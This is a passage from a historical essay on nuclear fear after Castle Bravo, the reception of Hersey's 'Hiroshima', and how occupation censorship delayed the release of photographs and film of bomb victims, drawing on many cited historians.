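Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died that September, and The New York Times called him the "world's first hydrogen-bomb casualty". The National Security Archive says he had liver disease, which the radiation may have aggravated, while Jacobs (2015), in *The Bravo Test and the Death and Life of the Global Ecosystem*, writes that the fallout killed him. The United States gave his widow a million yen, about $2,800. In January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses from its tests, without admitting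 liability.

By then Japan had a mass movement. According to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima*, Tokyo housewives and fishmongers started a petition against hydrogen bombs. It had more than 20 million signatures by December 1954. *My Life* (Nishimoto, 2013) reports a final count of 32 million, about a third of the population. In one poll from the time cited by the historian Lawrence Wittner, only 2 per cent of Japanese people approved of nuclear testing unconditionally.

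### Why the hydrogen bomb needed its own anchor

Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, thinks that no other test did as much as Castle Bravo to establish the grim realities of the thermonuclear age. People could already point to Hiroshima, but it was a poor guide to thermonuclear weapons.

The difference in scale was hard to take in. The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a weapon a thousand times as strong flattens buildings about ten times as far away, over about a hundred times the area. The Hiroshima bomb knocked down most wooden houses within two kilometres. A Bravo-sized bomb exploded at the most destructive height would do the same out to about 20 kilometres, enough to cover nearly any city in the world. Bravo's fallout, by Brookings' figure, covered some 7,000 square miles, roughly fourteen times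 the area of that blast damage.

Fallout could also hurt people whom nobody had attacked. Hiroshima's victims had nearly all been in or near the city, so someone in a neutral country could feel sorry for them and still feel safe. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations that Bravo made people realise that "we could encounter the contamination through our food, our water, and our air". India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks. Outside the tropics, the south-western United States received more fallout from the 1954 test series than anywhere else, about five times as much as Japan.

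Nobody can see, smell or taste radioactivity in a fish. People have to rely on an instrument and whoever is holding it, so the fear depends unusually heavily on whether anyone is measuring. At the end of 1954 the Japanese government accepted a looser standard, which the Americans had urged, and told local authorities to stop testing tuna. The market recovered, although the contamination continued.

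Bravo also gave scientists a way to explain how a nuclear war might threaten everybody. The editorials of 1945 had predicted human extinction without explaining how it would happen. In the summer of 1954 Nishiwaki took the Japanese measurements to Europe and showed them to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat used them to work out how the bomb was built. An ordinary atomic explosion had set off the hydrogen fuel, and neutrons from the fuel had split atoms in an outer uranium shell, producing far more radioactive material than anyone outside the programme had thought. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on the BBC that Christmas and then, with Albert Einstein's support, issued the manifesto that declared humanity's "continued existence" in doubt.

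### How much Americans feared fallout

The Japanese reaction is beyond dispute, but the reaction in the United States was weaker and slower. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a "full-blown fallout scare" by the end of the 1950s, after radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a radioactive element that collects in bone, was found in wheat and milk in 1959. Late that year, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. But in a broadcast kept by WGBH, a science journalist cited two surveys in which at least a third of the public had never heard of fallout.

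Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national opinion polls on testing and a possible ban, and concluded that worry about fallout had played only a limited part. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 per cent supported continued American tests and 28 per cent opposed them. Americans did strongly support a treaty that would stop Soviet tests as well, which helps to explain the 77 per cent, since the Soviet Union had also stopped testing.

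Graham's figures are a reason not to assume that Bravo meant to Americans what it meant to the Japanese. They measure what people wanted the government to do, though, and a person could worry about fallout in milk and still think it reckless to stop testing while the Soviets continued. Graham accepts that fallout helped to set the terms of the public debate. In 1959, when 64 per cent of Americans called war the country's most urgent problem, they may have been thinking more about Soviet missiles than about strontium. If so, their fear came from neither Hiroshima's survivors nor Bravo's, and it is hard to trace to any particular set of victims.

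### Deterrence

People may have been frightened without having much influence on governments. Many strategists would credit deterrence, not public feeling, for the fact that nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that armed forces had until then existed chiefly to win wars and would now have to prevent them. A leader considering an attack has to ask how many of the enemy's weapons would survive it. If even a few would reach the leader's own cities, nothing the war could win would justify the damage. Even a leader who pitied no one would be deterred by believing that the bombs work, as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown.

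According to Boyer's 1998 book, some Americans were hopeful from the start because they thought the bomb had made war too horrible to contemplate. Reader's Digest wrote in November 1945 that no lives had ever "been lost to greater purpose".

The aftermath of Bravo suggests how little public horror could influence military planners. In April 1954, as protests spread around the world, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a pause in testing. They accepted that a pause might be politically useful for a while, but they thought it would let the Soviet Union catch up, and they didn't consider the fishermen's condition.

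The years after 1963 are better evidence for deterrence. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground, which ended the fallout from their tests, and the public quickly lost interest. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's 1964 meeting, and the group disbanded. By 1965 only 16 per cent of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. Both superpowers went on building nuclear weapons, and neither used one in war. If public fear had been restraining leaders, the danger should have grown in the late 1960s, when the public stopped paying attention.

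Fear of retaliation does not easily explain the wars that Tannenwald starts from, in which nuclear states held back against countries with no bomb of their own. A defender of this view can answer that China and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed Soviet ally. That answer does not cover the Falklands, where Britain fought a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally likely to use them on its behalf. The record suggests that fear of retaliation restrained the superpowers from using nuclear weapons against each other, and that something else restrained nuclear states in at least some of the smaller wars.

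### Bravo had witnesses too

Defenders of the testimony view can reply that Bravo became famous because of the men it made sick. The United States meant to keep the details of the test secret, and the world learned of it when 23 sick men returned to Japan, where the press was free to report on them. Japanese newspapers covered their condition every day, and when Kuboyama died, the country mourned him by name. Another crew member, Oishi Matashichi, spent much of his later life lecturing about the test, often beside the boat, which became a museum in Tokyo.

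Far more Marshall Islanders than fishermen were exposed, but the islanders received much less attention. They asked the United Nations in April 1954 to stop the tests. The Atomic Energy Commission denied a marine's report that any of them had been hurt, and the United States paid the exposed islanders nothing until the mid-1960s. The size of the harm cannot explain the difference in attention, but the fishermen were in a Tokyo hospital, where reporters could talk to them.

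Japanese people also understood Bravo in light of the 1945 bombings. The American ambassador reported to Washington that many were asking why they "continue to be the world's only victims of A-bombs". Fear of the test in turn drew attention to the earlier victims. The petition had not mentioned helping survivors, so campaigners in Hiroshima proposed joining the two causes and holding a world conference in the city. It opened on 6 August 1955, and some 5,000 people, 52 of them from abroad, attended the conference and its related events. One of the organisers, Heiichi Fujii, had lost his father and younger sister in the bombing and became the first secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo a year later. According to *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Mizukawa, 2025), survivors had received too little attention until then, and that began to change when they spoke to the delegates.

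This reply shows that people feared fallout partly because they could follow the illness of men whose names they knew. But even on this account, a new fear came first in Japan and created the audience that the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki then addressed.

### Where the predictions differ

If fear follows tests, crises and arms races, it should come in waves that have little to do with how much testimony people have heard. Boyer finds three waves in the United States, one just after Hiroshima, one in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and one in Ronald Reagan's first term. Survivors had already been organised for years when the long lull between the last two waves came. The third wave coincided with their visit to the United Nations in 1982, but also with a sharp rise in tension between the superpowers.

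People who fear for themselves can also be expected to calm down when offered protection. A treaty that moved nuclear tests underground calmed Americans in 1963. Twenty years later, according to Boyer, Reagan stalled a popular campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals by proposing a missile shield that did not exist. Such a promise would not comfort someone who opposed the bomb because they had heard what it did to a child in Nagasaki.

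Weart's account implies that people would dread anything called "nuclear", including power stations, even though survivors' stories of the bomb are hardly relevant to them. The testimony view gives no particular reason to expect that.

The two views differ most about what will happen after the last hibakusha has died. If the testimony view is right, the restraint on governments should weaken. If the deterrence view is right, it should last as long as both sides can strike back, and the danger will come when a nuclear-armed state faces an enemy that cannot, or when a leader believes that a first strike or a missile shield would prevent retaliation. Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project physicist who wrote a book about the Lucky Dragon, asked Boyer, "If the memory of things is to deter, where is that memory?" He thought Americans had forgotten Hiroshima long before the witnesses were gone.

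## Did Hersey's "Hiroshima" change American minds?

Newspapers had been full of dread in August 1945, but a year later most Americans said the bomb hardly troubled them. In national surveys in June and August 1946, half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter said they worried. Eberhart reported that only one in seven of the unworried argued that the bomb posed no threat. Many of the rest left it to the government or had other things on their minds. One apple picker told an interviewer, "Let it come. I don't think about it."

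This was the public that might have read John Hersey's "Hiroshima" when the weekly magazine *The New Yorker* published it on 31 August 1946. The journalist Lesley Blume (2026), in *John Hersey Uncovers the Horror*, credits the article with "a major role in preventing nuclear war". Steve Rothman (1997), in *The Publication of "Hiroshima" in The New Yorker*, found that it led to no mass movement or law, and thought it probably had no specific effect on military strategy. Blume is considering decades and Rothman mostly the months after publication, so both could be right. The disagreement is easier to settle by looking separately at how the article affected readers' knowledge, their sympathy and their opinion of the bombing.

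### How Hersey reported it

William Shawn, the magazine's managing editor, had noticed that people had written millions of words about how the bomb was built and whether the United States should have used it, but almost nothing about what had happened in the city. In March 1946 he cabled Hersey in Shanghai, "No one has even touched it." Hersey was 31. He had reported the fighting on Guadalcanal and in Sicily, written a patriotic book about General MacArthur and his men, and won a Pulitzer Prize for a novel. Rothman thinks this record left defenders of the bomb with few ways to attack him.

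On the voyage to Japan, Hersey fell ill and read Thornton Wilder's novel *The Bridge of San Luis Rey*, which follows five people to the moment a bridge in Peru collapses under them. According to Raphael (2016), in *How John Hersey's Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb*, he had expected to describe the ruined city, and the novel gave him the idea of following a few people instead.

The authorities gave Hersey 14 days in Hiroshima, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fallout Review Hiroshima and After*. Alistair Cooke's December 1946 article, *The Bomb That Hersey Dropped*, says that Hersey went through a hospital's records of discharged patients, picked out a dozen or more, and tracked them down. Through an interpreter, he took people hour by hour through the morning of the bombing, checking their memories of such things as the weather and the newspapers, and he kept a notebook for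 each of them. One doctor, Masakazu Fujii, did not realise that Hersey was a journalist and gave him brief answers. Fujii later said that Hersey had remembered every word of their three-hour conversation.

Hersey interviewed several dozen survivors and chose six. Besides Fujii, they were Terufumi Sasaki, a young surgeon; Toshiko Sasaki, a clerk not related to him; Hatsuyo Nakamura, a tailor's widow with three small children; Wilhelm Kleinsorge, a German Jesuit; and Kiyoshi Tanimoto, a Methodist pastor. Hersey said he picked them because they had been good interview subjects. He did not claim they were a cross-section of the city, and a group with two doctors and two Christian clergymen certainly was not. But American readers probably had a doctor and a minister of their own, which must have made it easier to care about these ones.

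Hersey wrote the article in the United States, out of reach of the occupation's censors, and in August handed in 150 pages as a four-part series. Each part after the first needed an introduction, which Shawn thought weakened the story, so he proposed printing all of it in a single issue. Harold Ross, the founder and editor, took a week to agree. The three men then went through the text sentence by sentence, telling almost nobody on the staff, and Ross raised more than 200 queries. He asked whether a bicycle, being two-dimensional, could be "lopsided", and they changed the word to "crumpled". The issue went out with a summer picnic on its cover. In a note inside, the editors said that few people had yet understood how much the bomb could destroy, and asked readers to consider what it would mean to use it again.

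### The flat style and its critics

The article opens with Toshiko Sasaki at her desk in a tin works office at 8:15, turning to speak to the girl beside her. Then the ceiling falls and the bookcases behind her knock her to the floor, with her left leg twisted and broken under her. Hersey ends the passage by writing that, as the atomic age began, "a human being was crushed by books".

American readers had known for a year that many tens of thousands had died, but they could do little with such a number except be impressed by it. Lewis Gannett of the New York Herald Tribune wrote that when headlines report a hundred thousand dead, "the human mind refuses to react to mathematics". People gasped at the figure, he said, and went back to discussing the price of lamb chops. Hersey described a clerk turning to speak to a colleague, which anyone who has worked in an office can imagine.

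Hersey never tells his readers what to feel. Forty years later, he explained in a letter to Boyer that a show of passion would have put him between the reader and the survivors, and he wanted the experience to be as direct as possible. He also told his publisher, Alfred Knopf, that he had taken "great pains" to keep the tone of guilt about using the bomb to a minimum, as Greg Mitchell reports in Literary Hub's *The New Yorker Article Heard Round the World*. So if readers still thought the bombing was right after finishing the article, Hersey had not failed at what he set out to do.

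Some critics thought that Hersey should have attempted more. Dwight Macdonald disliked the "suave, toned-down, underplayed kind of naturalism" and did not think that such prose could cope with modern horrors. The New York Times praised the article in one editorial but complained in another that it gave "a picture of war's horrors as the world has long known them", and that the bare figure of 100,000 dead conveyed more about what was new.

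Mary McCarthy made the most serious objection, arguing that Hersey had shrunk the bomb to the size of a familiar catastrophe by writing about survivors, and that to do it justice he "would have had to interview the dead". The bookcase that fell on Miss Sasaki supports this argument, since an earthquake could have done the same. But Hersey also described radiation sickness, which no earthquake causes. McCarthy's standard would also rule out all survivor testimony, including everything the hibakusha told the United Nations and the Nobel Committee. In 1946, the alternative to survivors' accounts was a death toll.

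### How far it travelled

All 300,000 copies sold out at once, and the 15-cent magazine was soon reselling for 15 or 20 dollars. Albert Einstein tried to buy a thousand copies. About fifty newspapers got permission to print the text, for a fee that Cooke put at $1.50 per thousand of circulation, payable to the American Red Cross. The Book-of-the-Month Club sent a free copy to every member. Knopf published the book that autumn, and it sold more than three million copies in its first fifty years.

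The ABC radio network cancelled its normal programmes to broadcast a reading in four half-hour parts, starting on 9 September. Actors read the text without dramatising it, and ABC held back their names until the end so that listeners would concentrate on the words. They read a condensed version with cuts that Hersey had approved, according to the publisher's note in the first Penguin edition, which the website Aphelis reproduces. Rothman writes that they read the full text, but that must be wrong, because reading 31,000 words in two hours would take more than 250 words a minute. The BBC followed with readings on four consecutive nights, then repeated them all in one evening on the Light Programme, its entertainment service.

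Eberhart's surveys found, however, that fewer than four in ten Americans followed radio programmes about world affairs, and even among people with a college education the figure was six in ten. More than half read magazines, but mostly digests and weeklies full of fiction. ABC may have reached some people who didn't seek out the news, because it broadcast Hersey's article nationally at half past nine on a Monday evening. Blume adds that more than 500 American stations covered the article in some way. These figures count copies and broadcasts, and nobody can say how many people read or heard the article to the end.

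### What readers learned

Americans knew the basic facts of the bombing before they read Hersey. Wire reports had given enormous casualty figures within days, and in March 1946 Collier's magazine described men in striped shirts burned in strips and reported the blast pressure at 4,200 feet. In Boyer's view, most such articles used the statistics to introduce a plea for civil defence or international control, with little focus on the people.

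Hersey added an account of how people could survive the explosion and fall ill, or die, well after it. Raphael thinks his was the first publication to make ordinary American and British readers face the miseries of radiation sickness. The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey's "Hiroshima"* credits him with showing the human cost that officials had left out. Arthur Gelb of The New York Times, which had a bureau in Tokyo, recalled that most of his colleagues were at first unaware of the extent of the devastation.

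An effect on knowledge is the easiest of the three to believe in. The information was new to most readers, official secrecy had kept it scarce, and well-placed people admitted that they hadn't known it. But nobody seems to have asked how much of it the average listener remembered by Christmas.

### What readers felt

The letters to *The New Yorker* were overwhelmingly favourable. One college student admitted never having seen the inhabitants of the two cities "as individuals" before. Many readers wrote that they were ashamed of what their country had done. Ross had expected many subscribers to cancel, but according to Cooke only one man, from Brooklyn, complained that the issue had not amused him.

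The most striking letter came from a scientist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He wrote to a friend on 7 September 1946 that he had wept over the article. He remembered the champagne dinner that he and some forty colleagues had held on the evening of the bombing, and he was "filled with shame to recall the whoopee spirit". People sometimes quote the letter as if it had gone to the magazine, but he was not writing to the editors and had no reason to flatter them. It is close to a before-and-after record of one person's thinking. He was ashamed of the celebrating, but in the part that historians quote, he did not say that the United States should not have dropped the bomb.

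Another reader, a subscriber, thought Hersey's report "marvelous" and added, "Now let us drop a handful on Moscow." He may have been joking. If he meant it, he understood what the bomb did to people and wanted it used on more of them.

That letter comes from the only academic study of the reactions made at the time, which Joseph Luft and W. M. Wheeler published in the Journal of Social Psychology in 1948. Studying the mail was a sensible way to find out how the article had struck people, but any proportions found in the letters apply only to the people who wrote them. Many of them subscribed to a sophisticated magazine, and they cared enough to write. Readers who gave up after a few pages did not. *People Who Write In*, a thesis about the public's letters to Xerox, gives some idea of the distortion. The hostile writers tended to be conservative and the friendly ones did not, while people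 who never wrote fell somewhere in between. The hostile letters were also twice as long.

Letters written after publication also can't show what the writers thought before they read the article. Some had surely been uneasy about Hiroshima already and were glad that somebody had finally said so. But the college student and the scientist both describe a change. "Hiroshima" clearly made some Americans feel for people they had regarded a year earlier as an enemy population, though nobody can say what percentage.

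### What readers thought of the bombing

Americans could feel sorry for the victims without condemning the bombing, which the great majority of them had endorsed in August 1945. The first New York Times editorial is an example. Mitchell stresses that its writer thought the usual argument, that the bomb had saved more lives than it took, might look unsound to people who had read Hersey. Rothman stresses that the paper still did not regret the bombing.

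The historian Michael Yavenditti concluded in 1974 that this was the general pattern, and that the article had stirred Americans' consciences without reversing their approval. But he also wrote, in an opening paragraph that Aphelis quotes, that probably no other account of the bombings had been "more widely read and appreciated by Americans".

Boyer goes further and suggests that the article may have helped people stop thinking about the subject. He compares it to Stephen Crane's Civil War novel *The Red Badge of Courage*, which deepens readers' sense of what war is like without making them want to do anything. He imagines Americans feeling that they had now faced what they did and could "put all that behind us". This is a critic's interpretation, and he offers no measurements to support it. But Rothman's comparison with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which *The New Yorker* serialised about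 fifteen years later, makes it plausible. Carson named the people responsible for pesticide damage and explained what would have to change, while Hersey's article gave readers nothing in particular to ask of their government.

Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review, responded to the article with an editorial on 14 September. He asked whether Americans had any sense of responsibility for "the crime of Hiroshima and Nagasaki" and called for a national pause in normal life to think about it. He had questioned the motives for the bombing before he read Hersey, so he is not an example of a changed mind, and his question implies that he saw few changed minds around him. Some atomic scientists who had avoided the subject did begin to publicly criticise the decision to drop the bombs.

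Officials worried that others would follow. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime supervisor of the bomb project, was alarmed enough to prompt Henry Stimson's defence of the bombing in *Harper's* the following February. General Thomas Farrell, who had also worked on the project, wanted *The New Yorker* to run an article about six American prisoners whom the Japanese had mistreated, and what they thought of the bomb. Farrell had noticed that Hersey's method will produce sympathy for whichever six people a writer chooses. His reaction and Conant's are good evidence of what powerful men feared the article would do, but weak evidence that it was having that effect.

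President Truman, whose opinion mattered most, had not read "Hiroshima". On 7 October a gossip columnist reported him as saying that *The New Yorker* "just makes me mad". Ross sent three copies to the White House, and on 22 October the press secretary replied that Truman denied the remark and was happy to have the article. Greg Mitchell (2021), in *75 Years Ago*, found no record that he ever read it. Official reports and photographs had already horrified Truman in August 1945, so Hersey's article probably wasn't what kept him from using the bomb in Korea.

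Blume's larger claim, about later leaders, is hard to test because by then a president could have learned from many sources what the bomb did to people. She also reports that some American officials came to see the article as useful because it advertised the power of a weapon the Soviet Union did not yet have. Soviet writers attacked Hersey and played down the bomb. A reader in Moscow could have learned from the article to fear the bomb, as deterrence theorists would want, without pitying its victims.

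### The missing survey

Eberhart's second survey began in August 1946, just before the article appeared, and would have made an excellent baseline, but she reported no later round. No one seems to have surveyed Americans shortly before and shortly after publication with the same questions about what radiation does, how they felt towards the people of Hiroshima, and whether the bombing was right.

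Even a survey that October would have been hard to interpret, because other events could also have affected opinion. The United States had tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July. On 9 September, the day of ABC's first broadcast, newspapers quoted Admiral William Halsey, who had commanded the Third Fleet against Japan, calling the atomic bomb "an unnecessary experiment". Cousins's editorial came out five days later. Researchers would have had to compare people who had read or heard Hersey with those who had not, and allow for the likelihood that people who chose a 31,000-word article about Hiroshima already felt differently about it.

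## What censorship hid, and when the pictures appeared

When Americans read Hersey's article in 1946, they had seen mushroom clouds and flattened streets, but hardly any photographs of the people he described. Many writers blame American censorship for this, and some think the nuclear arms race might have gone differently if the public had seen the victims sooner. Both claims depend on what the censors held back, from whom, and until when. The photographs are usually said to have appeared in 1952, the Japanese film in 1970 and the American film in 1982. These dates are roughly right, but each has an exception.

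### Five weeks without censors

The Japanese government was the first to hide the damage. Hook (1988), in *Roots of Nuclearism*, went through the August and September 1945 issues of the Asahi Shimbun, a leading Japanese newspaper. On 7 August the newspaper reported that fire bombs had "slightly damaged" Hiroshima. A few days later, air-defence officials advised its readers that white underwear would protect them from burns.

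After Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, newspapers could print almost anything they liked for about five weeks. The Asahi published its first pictures of the two cities on 19 and 25 August. The paper also described burned patients in Hiroshima screaming for someone to kill them. On 29 August a Tokyo surgeon, Masao Tsuzuki, explained in the paper that radiation was killing people who had seemed to have only a scratch.

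Foreign readers heard about the radiation too. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett reached Hiroshima on 3 September, and two days later Britain's Daily Express put his account of the dying on its front page. When Burchett returned to Tokyo, General Farrell told him that he had "fallen victim to Japanese propaganda". On 13 September The New York Times carried Farrell's denial that the bomb had left dangerous radioactivity in the ruins. But *Life*'s 17 September issue, quoted in Time's *Figures in a Wasteland*, repeated Japanese doctors' reports of lost hair, bleeding gums and vomited blood. An American who read widely that autumn could have learned that people were dying of a strange illness, but could also have found an official reason to doubt it.

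### The press code and the censors

On 15 September the Asahi printed a statement by Ichiro Hatoyama, a future prime minister, who called the atomic bombing a worse war crime than using poison gas. The occupation authorities closed the paper for two days. On 19 September they imposed a press code on all Japanese publications and kept it in force until 31 October 1949. Grzybowski (2018), in *Knowledge and Power in Occupied Japan*, reproduces its ten rules, none of which mentions the atomic bomb. The rules required news to be true, banned "destructive criticism" of the Allies, and forbade anything that might "disturb the public tranquility", a rule that a censor could apply to almost any description of victims' burns.

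The Civil Censorship Detachment, a branch of military intelligence, did the checking. In the summer of 1946 it employed 8,734 people, more than 8,000 of them non-American civilians. *A fallout of silence* (Wetherall, 1988) quotes the figure from the book it reviews, *The Atomic Bomb Suppressed* (1986), for which the Swedish journalist Monica Braw worked through the occupation's records. National newspapers and book publishers had to submit their text before printing it. The censors also banned any mention of censorship, so readers could not tell that anything was missing.

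Regional newspapers printed first, then sent two copies to a branch office. Japanese staff there translated any suspect article for an American supervisor, according to the Chugoku Shimbun, Hiroshima's daily newspaper, which has searched the surviving files. The office then notified the offending paper or, in serious cases, summoned someone from it.

The censors also had a more detailed manual, the Key Log. The Chugoku Shimbun found no mention of the atomic bombings in the versions from May and September 1947, and thinks the manual first mentioned them in the version dated 2 January 1948. That version told censors to keep out criticism of the bombings and discussion of their long-term effects. By then newspapers had begun to report leukaemia among survivors. The censors checked 55 per cent of the Chugoku's articles about the bomb in 1946 and 84 per cent in 1948, so they were becoming stricter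 about Hiroshima.

### What they stopped and what got past them

The censors delayed survivors' own accounts. In March 1947 they received *Masako Does Not Collapse*, a 15-year-old girl's story of the bombing, and held it back partly because it implied that the bombing was a crime against humanity. It came out in 1949. They held up *The Bells of Nagasaki*, by the doctor Takashi Nagai, for two years and allowed it only with an American account of Japanese atrocities in Manila added. According to the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum's *Secrecy and Censorship*, the Hiroshima poet Shinoe Shoda had her poems printed secretly in 1947, although she had heard that breaking the rules would almost certainly mean the death penalty. MacArthur's censors also stopped the dispatches of the American reporter George Weller, the first journalist into Nagasaki, which went unpublished for almost sixty years.

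Japanese doctors could not publish their research on survivors' injuries until January 1949. Hook argues that this must have caused deaths, because doctors were facing an illness they had never seen and needed to share their findings. That is plausible, but he does not identify any patient who died because of it.

In May 1946 the Chugoku Shimbun ran an article on Tsuzuki's interim report about "A-bomb disease", and no censor checked it. Seventy-one of the newspaper's articles on the bomb went unchecked that spring. Yabui (2023) reports in *GHQ press code, imposed 78 years ago today, strictly controlled speech* that the newspaper published 1,505 articles on the bomb between March 1946 and October 1949. The files show that censors examined 679 of them and objected to only one, a 12-line article that broke the rules by referring to General MacArthur.

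Satoru Ubuki, a historian of the bombing, takes this to show how well the censorship worked, since editors avoided writing what they expected to regret. Kiyoshi Matsue, an editorial writer on the paper at the time, called checks after printing "the most frightening" because nobody could be sure beforehand what would cause trouble. But the managing editor, Shigetoshi Itokawa, remembered that nobody ever told him anything specific, and the paper was mostly interested in rebuilding the city. The occupation also burned many of its censorship records. Yabui (2024) concludes in *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Chugoku Shimbun and the press code* that the effect is probably impossible to measure.

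The Asahi is a better test, because there is a period of free reporting to compare with. It carried news of the bomb on 40 of the 43 days before the press code. In the following ten and a half months it ran 99 items, only 30 of them domestic news, and Ubuki found that criticism of the bombing "completely disappeared". Hook accepts that editors might have lost interest anyway. That could explain a decline in coverage, but not why no critical article appeared in nearly a year.

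### The photographs

Yoshito Matsushige, a 32-year-old newspaper photographer, was at home 2.7 kilometres from the hypocentre when the bomb exploded. Late that morning he reached Miyuki Bridge, where policemen were putting cooking oil on the burns of schoolchildren. He stood there for about 20 minutes before he could press the shutter. Then he moved a few metres closer and took a second picture, with tears clouding the viewfinder. He later looked into a burned-out streetcar, saw 15 or 16 naked bodies piled at the front, and put his camera away. He had film for 24 pictures but took seven, and five came out. Besides the two from the bridge, they show his wife clearing rubble from their barbershop, a collapsed fire station, and a bandaged policeman writing out ration certificates. *Atomic testament* (Wargowski, 2025) describes all five. They are the only known photographs of the destruction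 in Hiroshima that day, and they show the injured but none of the dead.

The Americans collected his prints a few weeks later, but "they didn't ask for the negatives", he told Greg Mitchell with a grin. Mitchell, a journalist who has written about the cover-up for decades, tells the story in *The Photographer and the Flash* (2019).

The Chugoku Shimbun found that its sister paper, the Yukan Hiroshima, printed three of Yoshito Matsushige's photographs of Hiroshima on 6 July 1946, including the two from the bridge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Yoshito Matsushige* wrongly dates the first publication of Hiroshima photographs to after the occupation ended in April 1952. Six days after publication, the censors ruled that the Yukan Hiroshima article was partly "disturbing" and anti-American. They called Matsushige in, told him that he should have asked first, and requested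 copies, which was a milder response than he had expected. The paper was local and only a month old, so few people outside Hiroshima can have seen the pictures.

A mass audience in Japan saw the pictures on 6 August 1952, when the magazine *Asahi Graph* published a special issue on the bombings. It sold out within hours, and the publisher reprinted it four times, bringing the total to about 700,000 copies. *Life* followed on 29 September with an article headed "When Atom Bomb Struck – Uncensored". According to the museum, the article included two of Matsushige's five photographs, but Mitchell writes that it included all five.

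Yosuke Yamahata's photographs of Nagasaki reached the public at about the same time. The Japanese army had sent him there to gather material for propaganda against the United States, and he began work early on the morning after the bombing. One picture shows an injured mother nursing her baby while she waits for first aid. The baby died soon afterwards. According to *Nagasaki the Day After*, most of the photographs were not shown until the book *Atomized Nagasaki* came out in August 1952.

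Americans had seen at least one survivor's injuries before then. On 1 September 1947 *Life* printed several pictures of Kiyoshi Kikkawa, a Hiroshima man with thick raised scars on his back and arms (Mizukawa, 2025). The press code did not apply to *Life*, which was published in the United States. Time's archive has a set of portraits of Hiroshima survivors, most of which *Life* never printed, according to *Hiroshima* (Cosgrove, 2014). Part of the reason Americans saw so few victims may be that editors chose other pictures.

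### The Japanese film

In September 1945 camera crews from the Tokyo newsreel company Nippon Eigasha began filming ruins, measurements and hospital patients in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They worked alongside Japanese scientists. In October American military police stopped one of the cameramen in Nagasaki, and the occupation banned further filming.

Lieutenant Daniel McGovern of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which was studying the effects of American air raids, saved the project because he wanted the film for the United States. He argued that the 26,000 feet of unedited film was nearly worthless until the people who had shot it put it in order. He got permission for them to finish under his supervision, and they completed a film of about 160 minutes in April 1946. The Americans shipped it to Washington in May. *From the STINKO to the USSBS Motion Picture Project* (Shigesawa, 2017) reconstructs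 these events from American archives.

Before giving up their footage, four of the Japanese crew secretly had a silent copy made and hid it in a ceiling. Their director, Sueo Ito, later said they were ready for "10 years of hard labor" if anyone found out.

When McGovern showed the finished film in Washington, Manhattan Project officials objected to releasing it because it showed how to calculate the height at which each bomb had exploded, and the government classified it. McGovern feared that the army would lose or destroy the film, so he quietly stored copies at an air force base in Ohio. The air force passed these copies to the National Archives in 1967, and by 1968 the United States had sent a copy to Japan, which had been asking for it for years.

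The film historian Erik Barnouw read about the return in a Japanese newspaper cutting. He watched the film at the Archives and cut it to 16 minutes, placing most of the pictures of the injured near the end. All three American television networks turned it down at first. NBC said it might use the film if it could find a "news hook". After a Boston Globe editorial attacked the networks, public television broadcast the film on 3 August 1970.

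Cinema audiences saw some of this newsreel footage in 1959, eleven years before American television showed it. Shigesawa found it in Alain Resnais's French feature film *Hiroshima Mon Amour*. The footage came from Nippon Eigasha's successor, which had inherited the print hidden in the ceiling. This contradicts Mitchell's statement in *Hiroshima Film Cover-up Exposed* that the public saw none of the footage for 25 years.

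### The American colour film

The colour footage was shot on film meant for air force publicity. Commanders in the Army Air Forces wanted independence from the army, and they had seen how impressive the navy looked in a colour documentary. They stocked up on colour film to record their bombing campaigns, but the war ended suddenly and left a large supply unused on Guam. McGovern asked to use it in Japan.

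He toured bombed cities by train from January 1946 with a crew of 11, including the young lieutenant Herbert Sussan. They shot about 90,000 feet of film, between a fifth and a third of it in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Doctors brought patients out to show their burns. In one hospital Sussan filmed a boy whose whole back was raw, and did not expect him to live. The boy, Sumiteru Taniguchi, became one of Japan's best-known hibakusha campaigners (Mitchell, *The Great Hiroshima Cover-Up*, 2011).

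McGovern hoped to make a documentary for American cinemas. He later remembered Warner Brothers telling him that the war was over and the studio no longer worked for the government. According to Mitchell, the Atomic Energy Commission blocked the project. In March 1947 an air force major wrote that the film should be secret until the commission cleared it. The military used some of it for training. Sussan asked President Truman to let the public see it, and a Truman aide replied that such a film would lack "wide public appeal".

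Shigesawa's most important finding is that the air force had declassified the colour footage by 1961 and gave it to the National Archives in 1962. Mitchell, who dates the declassification to the 1970s, quotes an archivist who told him that if nobody knows to ask for a film, "it's as closed as when it was classified". That is fair, but it describes neglect more than secrecy, because for about 17 years anyone who had heard of the reels could have asked to see them.

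In 1979 Sussan visited an exhibition of atomic bomb photographs at the United Nations and recognised frames from his own film. He told one of the organisers, a Tokyo teacher called Tsutomu Iwakura, who traced the reels. About 200,000 Japanese people then gave money to buy a copy, ten feet at a time. The first documentary to result from the campaign, *Prophecy*, had its New York premiere in June 1982. Mitchell thinks the first American film to use the footage was *Dark Circle*, that autumn, but Shigesawa also lists *The Atomic Café*, which was already popular in June, among the films that used it.

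### How complete and how deliberate it was

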